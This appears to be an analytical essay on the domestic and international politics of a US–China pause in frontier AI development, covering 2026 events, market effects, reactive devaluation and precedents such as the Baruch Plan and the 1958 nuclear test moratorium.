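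A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote needed to ratify a treaty by making an executive agreement instead. Nixon sent part of SALT I to both chambers of Congress in this form, and Obama used the same route for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, from which Trump later withdrew. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) explain in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace* that a president who avoids ratification also loses the other party's support, so a new administration can easily abandon the deal.

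Even an executive agreement, which doesn't require formal ratification, may need ordinary majorities in Congress to put its terms into effect. The United States has no safety law specific to AI, so a president who promised Beijing a limit on training might need a new law to impose it on American companies. An executive agreement would suit a joint pause of three months reasonably well, but a halt that could last decades, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would need a commitment that the next president could not cancel.

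### Voters, parties and companies in 2026

Garekar reports that in mid-September, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, congressional leaders said something should be done about AI but had no firm plans. The public was growing more negative about AI and data centres. In October, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

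A majority who think AI is moving too fast may not support a pause, let alone one that the United States begins before China. Poll answers probably depend a lot on what people read about China in the question. In Mattes and Weeks' experiment, people who read that relations with China were very tense disliked a one-sided concession even from a hawk. A question about a joint pause with inspections would probably get much more support than one about stopping alone. A president would learn little about support for either kind of pause from a question about safety that left China out.

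Even clear majority support among the public may not help a treaty much in the Senate. Just before the New START vote, a Pew Research Center survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. The president still had to make concessions to win senators' votes. People notice data centres more than warheads because data centres are built near their homes and use a lot of electricity. That could make AI a stronger electoral issue than arms control, but anger about a local data centre might lead to planning rules without voters ever considering a treaty.

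The Democrats won the midterms, and some of them want to go much further than the administration. In late November, VOA reports, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development" and ban artificial superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay about losing control of AI by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, has warned that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium.

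Trump can veto a pause that Congress passes, and members of Congress cannot negotiate with China on his behalf. Democratic pressure might even make a pause harder for him to accept. If voters see a pause as a Democratic policy, Republican senators who support it will seem to have given in to Democrats as well as to China. A Democratic president would be seen as a dove and would need Republicans to endorse a pause, and some of those Republicans may have spent years promising to win the AI race.

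The companies could in principle supply expert endorsers. An executive who asks the government to limit the executive's own product ought to be believable for the same reason as a hawk who makes peace, because both are acting against what people expect of them. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, attacked this idea. He said that Amodei's appeal in September smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to keep out newer rivals. He also said that the companies' wish to slow down was not purely altruistic, because they faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that any company that was afraid of its own models could stop without asking permission.

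Trump made a different argument against the same executives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the whole thing a hoax. His argument conflicts with Sacks's, since a rule that protects leading companies from competition would not bankrupt them. Who is closer to the truth depends on the rule. Expensive audits favour companies that can afford them, but a ceiling on training lets smaller competitors catch up and takes away the next product the leaders had hoped to sell.

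Sacks is probably right about liability, but his point makes the warnings more believable. A company that fears lawsuits over a cyberattack must think one could happen. His advice to stop voluntarily is weaker, because a company that stopped would lose customers to its rivals while the danger from those rivals continued.

The companies have lobbied on both sides. OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter that employees of the leading companies signed, and Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismisses the risks as overblown, and Trump called the warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Huang at a conference on 14 September. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier training needs, so Huang has at least as clear a commercial interest as Amodei does. If senators discount everyone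 with money at stake, a president who wanted a pause would have to seek endorsements from generals, intelligence officials and hawkish members of Congress.

### What a pause could do to savings

Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI in July 2026, and that a record one-third of US wealth was in the same shares. On those figures, a 10% fall in AI-related shares would take about 4% off the market and a little over 3% off the country's wealth. Many of the people who lost money would own the shares through a pension or an index fund, without having chosen to invest in AI.

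The figures include more than a pause would put at risk, because the companies they cover also earn money from existing models, which would stay in use, and from businesses that have little to do with AI. The most exposed companies would be those whose share prices depend on investors expecting training runs to keep growing and to need ever more chips.

Share prices fell sharply on some days in the autumn of 2026, but it is hard to blame much of that on talk of slowing down AI. In mid-September, soon after Amodei's essay, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 1% in a day. In a headline, NDTV Profit attributed the fall to both the slowdown calls and oil at $110 a barrel, and another headline also listed bets on what the Federal Reserve would do. With a fall of that size and several causes arriving together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The Nasdaq reached a record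 in October, so the calls did no lasting damage.

The fall in November was much larger. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. That last worry relates to limits on AI, but it concerns American building rules, not a pause with China.

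Investors have never had to price in a real pause. Trump had ruled one out by the time most of them were thinking about it, so the recovery after September may only show that they believed him. If he changed his mind, shares could fall much further than they did that month. AI shares also fell sharply in November without any pause, and a president who announced one shortly before such a fall would get the blame.

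The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, which proposes a joint limit on new data centres, accepts that a slowdown would likely cause a stock market correction. It argues that a managed fall now would be better than a bigger one later, after companies have borrowed more. It also predicts that AI companies would benefit, because customers are years behind in using what current models can do, and a joint slowdown would let revenue catch up with spending. Even if this is right, a leader would find it hard to persuade voters, because they would see the loss in their accounts immediately and nobody could show them the larger loss they had avoided.

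### China's leaders answer to fewer people

Xi doesn't have to win an election or get a treaty through a hostile senate, but autocrats can also face consequences at home for backing down. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that senior officials in most autocracies can punish a leader who does so, if they can organise without the leader finding out and keep their own jobs afterwards. This threat makes the leader's word more believable only if foreign governments can see it. In her statistical tests, democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in showing resolve. The exceptions included personalist regimes, where one person controls the security services and appointments.

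Her main example is the Soviet Union. Stalin controlled the secret police and could destroy anyone who plotted against him. Nikita Khrushchev lacked that control, and in 1964 his colleagues removed him after making sure they had the KGB's support. Nearly all of those colleagues kept their posts.

China's ruling party has collective bodies like those that removed Khrushchev. But Xi looks harder to remove than Khrushchev was, because he ended the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and has promoted allies and purged generals. This leaves him freer to agree to a pause but also to break it. American officials cannot easily tell whether anyone in Beijing would punish him for breaking it, so they need inspections more than they would if his colleagues could visibly hold him to the agreement.

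Goldfien's theory in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) also gives autocrats more room to compromise. Goldfien argues that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies, because they can persuade voters, but that doves are best placed to do so in autocracies. A dictator has little need to persuade the public, and the officials who might remove him already know a good deal about foreign affairs, so whether he wants a deal matters more. Goldfien's two cases are the end of the Cold War, under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the peace between Israel and Egypt, under Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. In 1977, security men broke up a student protest against Sadat's trip to Jerusalem. Several of his foreign ministers and other aides resigned during the peace process, but he carried on.

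Both cases ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often such pairs of leaders fail. The labels are also hard to apply in advance. Goldfien counts Sadat as a dove even though Sadat launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Both autocrats also fared badly later. Islamist soldiers who opposed the peace with Israel assassinated Sadat in 1981. Gorbachev survived a coup attempt by hardliners in 1991, but by the end of that year he had lost his office and the Soviet Union had dissolved. A Chinese leader who studied these cases might conclude that making peace can be dangerous even for a dictator who doesn't face elections.

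Nationalism would be a problem for Xi mainly if a pause looked unequal. Chinese schools teach the history of treaties that foreign powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century. Anyone who wanted to accuse Xi of weakness could easily point to American inspectors approving training runs in a Chinese data centre. Censors could keep most of that criticism off the internet, but they would find it harder to stop officials and military officers from thinking it. Giving Chinese inspectors the same role in American data centres would help, since Xi could present it as proof that the United States had accepted China as an equal.

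A pause would also affect growth, and officials' careers depend partly on meeting the government's annual growth target. The direct economic damage would probably be smaller in China than in the United States. Xi valued the core industries of the smart economy at a trillion yuan or more, and a trillion yuan is less than 1% of China's annual output. Chinese families also keep far more of their wealth in property than in shares. But local officials who have promised results from AI would not welcome a pause, because property has been a poor investment for years and Beijing wants new sources of growth.

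### Could Trump do what Nixon did?

Before the September summit, Continuations suggested that Trump could reshape his legacy by agreeing a slowdown with Xi, much as Nixon did by going to China. The post predicted this would be popular, since opposition to data centres is one of the few things the American left and right share. Trump has met Xi twice since then, in Washington and in Shenzhen, and has not tried to agree a slowdown.

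Trump would have some advantages in agreeing to a pause. Few people would suspect him of having long wanted to slow AI down. He has called the danger a hoax, so if he said the evidence had changed his mind, many voters would take the danger more seriously than if Ansari warned them about it. Republican politicians would have reason to defend a deal by their own president, and Democrats who want a pause would find it awkward to attack him. He also cannot run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than Nixon did in 1972.

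In 2018 two teams of researchers disagreed about whether Trump could use this advantage with North Korea. Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation would help him sell a deal at home. Kreps and colleagues doubted it, because a hawk has to be moderate enough to make concessions, as Nixon was when he accepted Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland were one China. Kreps and colleagues also expected Democratic voters to dislike any deal Trump made, and other voters to lose interest quickly. Obama's gain in popularity after American forces killed Osama bin Laden, for example, lasted only a few weeks.

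Trump met Kim Jong Un, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. Trump never had a deal to sell to voters, so the episode does not show whether they would accept one more readily from a hawk. It does support the warning about concessions, since a hawk's advantage at home is of little use without terms that both leaders can accept. On AI, Trump has said that he is not looking to open American systems up.

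His reputation as a hawk on China is also weaker than Nixon's was. He has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and he said in September that Xi shared his wish to leave AI alone. Senators who want tighter chip controls could argue that he had been soft on China all along. They might also distrust a deal simply because Xi praised it, a bias known as reactive devaluation. Nixon's trip also did not require investors to accept a fall in the value of their shares.

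Nixon and Reagan also had partners who wanted an agreement, and Goldfien gives those partners as much credit as the hawkish presidents. In 1986 Nixon encouraged Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish president. Gorbachev wrote after Reagan's death that what mattered most was that Reagan "had the trust of the American people". Xi has a similar reason to deal with Trump, because a Republican who signs a pause can probably bring more Republican senators with him than a Democrat could. But Trump abandoned the Iran agreement, and Xi has to consider whether the next president would do the same to a pause. So far Xi has not pressed Trump for limits as Gorbachev pressed Reagan.

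On this evidence, a short joint pause with inspections would probably do Trump less political harm than it would do a Democratic president. Starting a pause alone would be much harder for him to defend, because his critics could attack the concession before China had given anything in return. The larger obstacle is that he doesn't seem to want either kind of pause.

### The blame for refusing

A president who refuses to pause also takes a political risk. If an AI system caused a disaster, opponents would ask what he had known and done about it. Trump has made himself unusually easy to blame by dismissing the warnings and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He could accuse the companies of recklessness, and has already threatened one executive with prison, but voters might ask why he had not stopped them, especially since he showed in June that he could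 take a model off the market.

For most leaders, this threat is weaker than the political damage from pausing. Suppose a disaster would lower a president's approval by 40 points, and pausing first would lower it by as much as the gesture did in Mattes and Weeks' experiment. A hawk who cared only about approval would pause if doing so reduced the chance of a disaster during his term by more than 30 percentage points. A dove would need a reduction of almost 88 points. Very few people think AI is that dangerous over so short a period, and one country's pause would remove only part of the danger.

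A successful pause also gives a leader no visible result to take credit for. If no disaster happens, critics can say there was never any danger, and the leader cannot prove them wrong. A successor has to deal with any disaster that happens after the leader leaves office. Fear of voters gives a leader the least reason to prevent the worst disasters, because those would leave no one alive to vote.

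A smaller disaster, such as an AI attack on a power grid or a hospital system, could quickly make a pause look less like surrender, and a leader might then gain support by proposing one. Some politicians may be waiting for an event like that before they act, which means relying on the first serious disaster being small enough to recover from.

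## How do accusations of slowing a rival affect a deal between two powers?

Even if a disaster made voters want a pause, a president who proposed one would still have to convince a rival country that it was not a trick. In September 2026, Donald Trump and China's state media attacked the same plan to slow AI. Trump said it would help China, while the state media said it was designed to hold China back.

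### Two weeks in September

The US and Chinese governments were already arguing about AI when Dario Amodei published his essay. On 8 September, three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly on AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

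In the essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and that the United States should keep its export controls on chips. He assured American readers that coordinated pacing would not make their country lose its lead.

The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions for containing China. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). If he is right, slowing down would make Americans less safe.

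On Monday, when a reporter asked about the essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He didn't say which part of the essay he meant, and news agencies interpreted his reply differently. The Associated Press story on ABC News presented it as a response to the proposed curbs on China. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presented it as a response to company heads who wanted to slow AI down, and did not mention chips.

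Trump described the campaign for an AI slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments had meanwhile said that halting AI was not an option, so the slowdown had little support from any large government.

Two days later Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued Trump's complaint more fully. Leavy thinks a country can win at AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open model that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model family, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants evaluators to test each model before release and somebody to remain responsible for it afterwards, which is hard to combine with open models. Leavy therefore thinks the plan would slow the United States on both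 routes.

Trump returned to the subject on 26 September, as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended. He said the United States would not put on the brakes, and added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." In the remarks CBS News quoted, he didn't say who "they" were. He probably meant the people asking for a slowdown, who by then included the heads of three leading American AI companies, since he mentioned China separately as the country that was behind. But an official in Beijing could easily have heard an accusation against China, two days after Xi had spoken at the White House about keeping AI under human control.

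Trump has also used the argument well beyond Amodei's plan. Hagstrom (2026) reports in *China 'respects' Trump's decision to refer to artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* that by 27 September he was warning that opposition to data centres only benefits Beijing. Many Americans who oppose a data centre are not thinking about China.

### Each complaint fits half of the plan

Trump and the Global Times can't both be right about which country the whole plan favours, but each considered only half of it. Slowing American companies would reduce the United States' lead unless China slowed down too, so an American who looks only at that part will think the plan favours China. A Chinese official may look only at the withholding of chips, which would make it harder for China to catch up, and conclude that the plan favours the United States.

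Amodei may have needed both parts of his proposal to have any hope of persuading Washington. He promised that the United States would stay ahead in order to reassure Americans, but Chinese readers could quote that promise as proof that he wanted to hold China back. Any politician who argues for a pause at home will face the same difficulty, because the rival government can read the same speech.

The suspicion is also partly reasonable, because a plan can make both countries safer and still favour one of them. In the earlier illustration, two evenly matched states each value winning at 10, losing at −10 and a catastrophe at −100. Suppose a joint plan cuts the risk of catastrophe by three-quarters but gives the state that proposed it a 70% chance of winning, instead of 50%. The table shows each state's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

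| | Racing carries a 20% risk, the plan 5% | Racing carries a 2% risk, the plan 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, if both race | −20 | −2 |
| The plan's author | −1.2 | 3.5 |
| The other state | −8.8 | −4.5 |

In the first column, the other state is right that the plan favours its rival, but it should still accept, because accepting gives it −8.8 and refusing gives it −20. In the second column, it should refuse. With these numbers, any state that puts the risk from racing above about 5% should accept the plan.

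A government that rejects a plan only because it favours the rival probably thinks the danger is small or doubts that the plan would reduce it. It might also be holding out for better terms. Outsiders will find these motives hard to tell apart, because a government that is bargaining has good reason to sound as indignant as one that isn't worried about AI.

### What chip controls and copying have done to trust

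Any American offer to China comes after seven years of US efforts to slow China's technological progress. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment as early as 2019 and of AI chips from 2022, then tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years. Smugglers have still brought advanced chips into China.

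American supporters of these controls see them as defensive, but Chinese leaders see a rival cutting off something their economy needs. They respond by building their own chip industry, which then worries Washington. Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma, in which one state acts to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and reacts, and both may end up worse off even if neither is aggressive. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest makes a conflict between the two countries more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

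Amodei is in a particularly awkward position to make an offer to Beijing because his company has lobbied for the controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying in the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by Chinese entities. In its May policy paper, Anthropic said the present task was largely to avoid making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a pause would serve the same purpose.

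Other companies profited from talk of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the American technology companies Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China while winning large defence contracts. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He now warns about losing control of AI. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, but people who remember his testimony will be harder to persuade.

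Even a safety measure can now look like an attempt to contain a rival. When the White House restricted two Anthropic models in June over weak cybersecurity safeguards, it demanded that the company cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone, including Americans. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a commentary in the state-run China Daily, compared the order to Cold War tactics. The White House had encouraged that comparison by aiming the order at foreigners.

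Some Chinese accusations are weak evidence about the proposals they target. Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) made much the same charge against American restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, eighteen months before Amodei's essay. A newspaper that describes nearly every American AI policy as containment would presumably describe a fair offer that way too.

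Not all Chinese writers react this way. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a Chinese commentary that called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though the earlier essay of his that it discussed treats the Communist Party as an existential threat. In April, Chinese sites republished a commentary on Senator Bernie Sanders's concerns about AI and his proposal for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Yi Zeng and another prominent Chinese academic, Xue Lan, had taken part in the discussion Sanders hosted. These commentators are not officials, but their writing suggests that a Chinese audience will listen to an American warning even when it dislikes the speaker's politics.

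Distillation makes Americans suspicious in a similar way. Copying a model's abilities usually costs far less than developing them independently, and the copier's questions can look to the model's owner like those of any heavy user.

Distillation would also complicate a pause. If both countries stopped large training runs, American companies would still sell access to their best existing models, and Chinese developers could keep training smaller models on the answers. The American lead might shrink even while both countries kept to the agreement, so Washington would want a rule against distillation. But China's Commerce Ministry says many AI companies use the technique, and Beijing would probably see such a rule as protection for American firms.

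### Should Washington keep the controls during talks?

In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation that studies Asia, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to work with it on frontier AI safety while denying China the computing power to build frontier AI.

Supporters of the chip controls make a good case for keeping them until inspections exist, because a country with fewer chips can gain less by cheating. The controls also give Washington something to trade, which it would lose by lifting them before talks began. Chips sold today would still be running when a pause started, and inspectors would have to find them. American allies enforce some of the restrictions at a cost to their own companies, and they might stop if they expected Washington to bargain the rules away.

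Critics reply that the controls make themselves less effective over time. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that they may speed up China's development of its own high-end chips and shift supply chains out of reach of future controls. A Chinese chip industry that matures in ten years would come too late to matter if AI transforms the balance of power within three, but if AI takes a decade or more to do so, the United States may have helped China become a stronger competitor.

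That industry would also complicate a pause. Inspectors can track chips fairly easily while a few firms outside China make nearly all the best ones, but tracking would be much harder if Chinese factories produced large numbers that no foreigner had counted. So the controls make cheating less rewarding now but may make it harder to detect later.

New controls can clash with talks. In November, the US Commerce Department published interim rules to restrict China's remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never* lists such data centres among the ways Chinese companies had kept close to the frontier, so the rules had a real purpose. Beijing warned of countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*.

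Under the 2025 truce between the United States and China, Washington agreed to hold off on new technology curbs and Beijing agreed to keep critical minerals flowing. American officials complain that rare earths are arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than they expected, and China can now complain about the new chip rules. Because the two governments haven't agreed on what counts as a steady flow or a new curb, each can accuse the other of breaking the deal first.

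Keeping the existing controls during talks seems better to me than lifting them, at least until inspectors can count chips in both countries. Adding new controls in the week of a summit is much harder to defend. Washington could promise to add none while talks continue, except in response to breaches it had defined beforehand, and could say which controls it would relax in return for which inspections. Without such a statement, Chinese officials have good reason to expect the controls to stay whatever they agree to.

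### Experiments on who makes the offer

Reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it, would make matters worse even if the terms were fair. The best-known evidence comes from a survey by Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues at Stanford University in the 1980s. They showed pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers, and varied only who they said had proposed it. Of those told it came from President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

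A second study by the group found that people can value a concession less because it is being offered. Stanford students were demanding that the university sell its shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises, selling some of the shares immediately and setting a deadline for selling them all. Among students told that the university was about to do neither, 69% thought the immediate partial sale was the bigger concession. The figure was 40% among those told that the university was about to make the partial sale, and 85% among those told that it was about to set the deadline.

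Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross tested the idea in an ongoing conflict in 2002. Israeli Jews had far more at stake than the Californian pedestrians, but they still rated a real peace plan that their own government had written less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

Some of this discounting is rational, because a rival's authorship is evidence about a plan. Suppose an official thinks half of all possible pause plans are fair and half favour the rival, and that the rival would propose 80% of the plans that favour it but only 40% of the fair ones. If the official learns that the rival wrote a plan, they should lower the chance that it is fair from 50% to 33%. The official is biased if they mark the plan down further than that, or keep doing so after experts have checked every clause. None of these studies cleanly separates this bias from sensible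 inference. The Stanford students, for example, could have reasoned that a university would choose whichever concession gave up less.

The participants were also ordinary citizens and students who had a few minutes to read a short description, while negotiators have months and staff to examine a text. But negotiators report to politicians, who worry about how the public will react, and the public will mostly learn who proposed the deal and whether the other side seems pleased with it.

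Leaders may not be able to ease such suspicion by asking people to see the matter from the rival's side. In parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both publics. They also found that taking the other side's perspective can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their own country's goals or identity.

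### How suspicion changes the terms

Each government will want the other to move first. Bessent says the United States can't pause because China won't, while the Chinese state broadcaster's account calls for proof that American rules bind American companies. Waiting seems politically safe at home because a leader looks tougher responding to a concession than making one, but if both governments wait, neither will move.

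Each power will also insist that the terms look equal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Beijing uses all the tools of state power to give its own technology companies as large an advantage as possible. An American negotiator who believes that will look for unequal treatment in every clause, and so will a Chinese negotiator who has dealt with American chip controls. But two countries can't be equal in every respect if they start at different levels, such as when one has 100 units of computing power and the other has 10.

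| Rule | First country keeps | Second country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives up half | 50 | 5 |
| Each gives up 5 units | 95 | 5 |
| Neither may have more than 5 units | 5 | 5 |

All three rules treat the countries equally in some sense. The second country ends up with 5 units under each rule, while the first keeps between 5 and 95, depending on the rule. The stronger country will probably argue that equal sacrifice is fair, and the weaker one will probably argue that equal limits are fair. Each can accuse the other of seeking an advantage.

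Leaders often avoid that argument by using vague language. On 20 November, back from Asia, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply in each country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference, he said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China.

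The announcement was a change for a president who had treated calls for a slowdown as help for China. Reactive devaluation may partly explain it, because these guardrails came from him and Xi rather than from Amodei. But he was also under pressure from growing technology outages at home, and voters had just shown their dislike of data centres. Without a text, nobody can tell whether the guardrails would limit development.

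Vague wording makes it easier for two leaders to announce a deal, because neither has visibly given anything up, but it is much less useful for a pause. If the text leaves the limit unclear, each government will read it in its own favour and may sincerely believe the other is cheating.

A leader who has made a concession may also deny it. Trump ruled out slowing AI development on the same day that the American and Chinese governments announced their channel for AI incidents. His statement was accurate because the channel placed no limits on either country. Under a real pause, an American president who told voters that the country had given up nothing would damage the deal, because its opponents in Beijing could ask why China had accepted limits.

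### Ways to make an offer easier to accept

A neutral author should help, judging by the Stanford survey, in which people rated the policy analysts' plan almost as highly as Reagan's. For AI, a neutral author is hard to find. Beijing would readily suspect American companies and campaign groups, and Washington would probably distrust a United Nations draft because the UN is China's preferred venue. A small group of American and Chinese scientists could write a plan together, and a third government could then present it to both capitals. American mediators did something similar for Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, when they kept revising a single draft that neither side had written. This approach would make it harder for either government to reject the plan over who wrote it, though each would still check which side it favoured.

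Trump and Xi could also announce a deal at the same moment, so that neither appeared to be responding to the other's demand. Someone would still have to make the first private approach, and a leak could revive the question of who gave way. A negotiator can reduce that risk by showing the rival several packages and asking which it prefers before offering any of them. The students thought less of a concession once the university was about to make it, which suggests why it helps to ask first.

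The proposer could answer China's suspicion most directly by accepting limits first. If Washington opened an American data centre to inspectors, or stopped its own largest training runs for a month before asking China to follow, Beijing could hardly call it a scheme to slow only China. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it committed itself to embedded evaluators before asking governments to require them of its competitors. The Global Times still attacked the essay, perhaps because the evaluators burden China's rival far less than the chip controls burden China.

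A limit of this kind also gives the proposer's opponents at home their best argument. The more the United States gives up in a first step, the more convincing the step is in Beijing, but the more it looks in Washington like the gift to China that Trump described. A sensible first step would therefore be easy to reverse and would expire on a fixed date unless China matched it. It would also have to show Chinese officials something they could not learn from a speech, such as how many chips a large American data centre holds and what they are used for.

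## What do earlier arms and climate agreements show about going first?

Since 1946, governments have moved first to limit atomic bombs, nuclear tests, germ weapons and greenhouse gases. Some of these moves lasted decades and others months. One plausible rule is that a first move lasts if the weapon has little military value to the country giving it up, if cheating is visible, or if the main rival moves too. Five well-documented cases fit the first condition better than the other two.

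### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, beginning with uranium and thorium, and license the rest. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after this system, including punishments for breaking the rules, was working. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific seventeen days after the speech.

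The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the United States. The proposed international authority would have started with a survey of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the Americans kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan with little to lose. The two countries would have been unequal even after every stage was complete, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, which Soviet scientists would have promised not to attempt.

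The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would ban atomic bombs, destroy them within three months, and then work out how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the Soviet veto in the Security Council, which Baruch wanted to remove in atomic matters so that no great power could block its own punishment. Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets.

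Baruch's critics at home disagreed with each other. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about its research and its uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the United States could give up the bomb only after there was an enforceable ban on war. The columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission.

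The scientists behind the plan did not trust inspection alone, so they wanted the authority to own the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be an obvious violation. They also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding a substance that made it useless for bombs, but the method never worked well enough to rely on. Because of secrecy, American military planners assumed in January 1946 that the country had 196 bombs, when it had about seven.

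On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union then stopped the plan with its veto in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from his personal files to describe how, in November 1946, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told him that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for saying nothing about international control. Stalin agreed to add inspections, and he had already told an American journalist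 that strict control was necessary. Yet forty years later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. A government can evidently call for control in public while racing in private, which is a reason not to read too much into speeches about AI by Xi or any other leader.

A Soviet diplomat frankly told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The aide concluded that even stopping bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspectors. He may have been right, but Washington never stopped production. The Baruch Plan is therefore evidence of how a country that is behind treats a leader's offer, but it doesn't show how that country would respond if the leader stopped.

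### The test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons without waiting for the other powers, but it kept the right to resume if they did not follow. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little at first by stopping. The Americans were ahead, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told the White House that same week that it expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003). The United States and Britain kept testing over the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed after six months.

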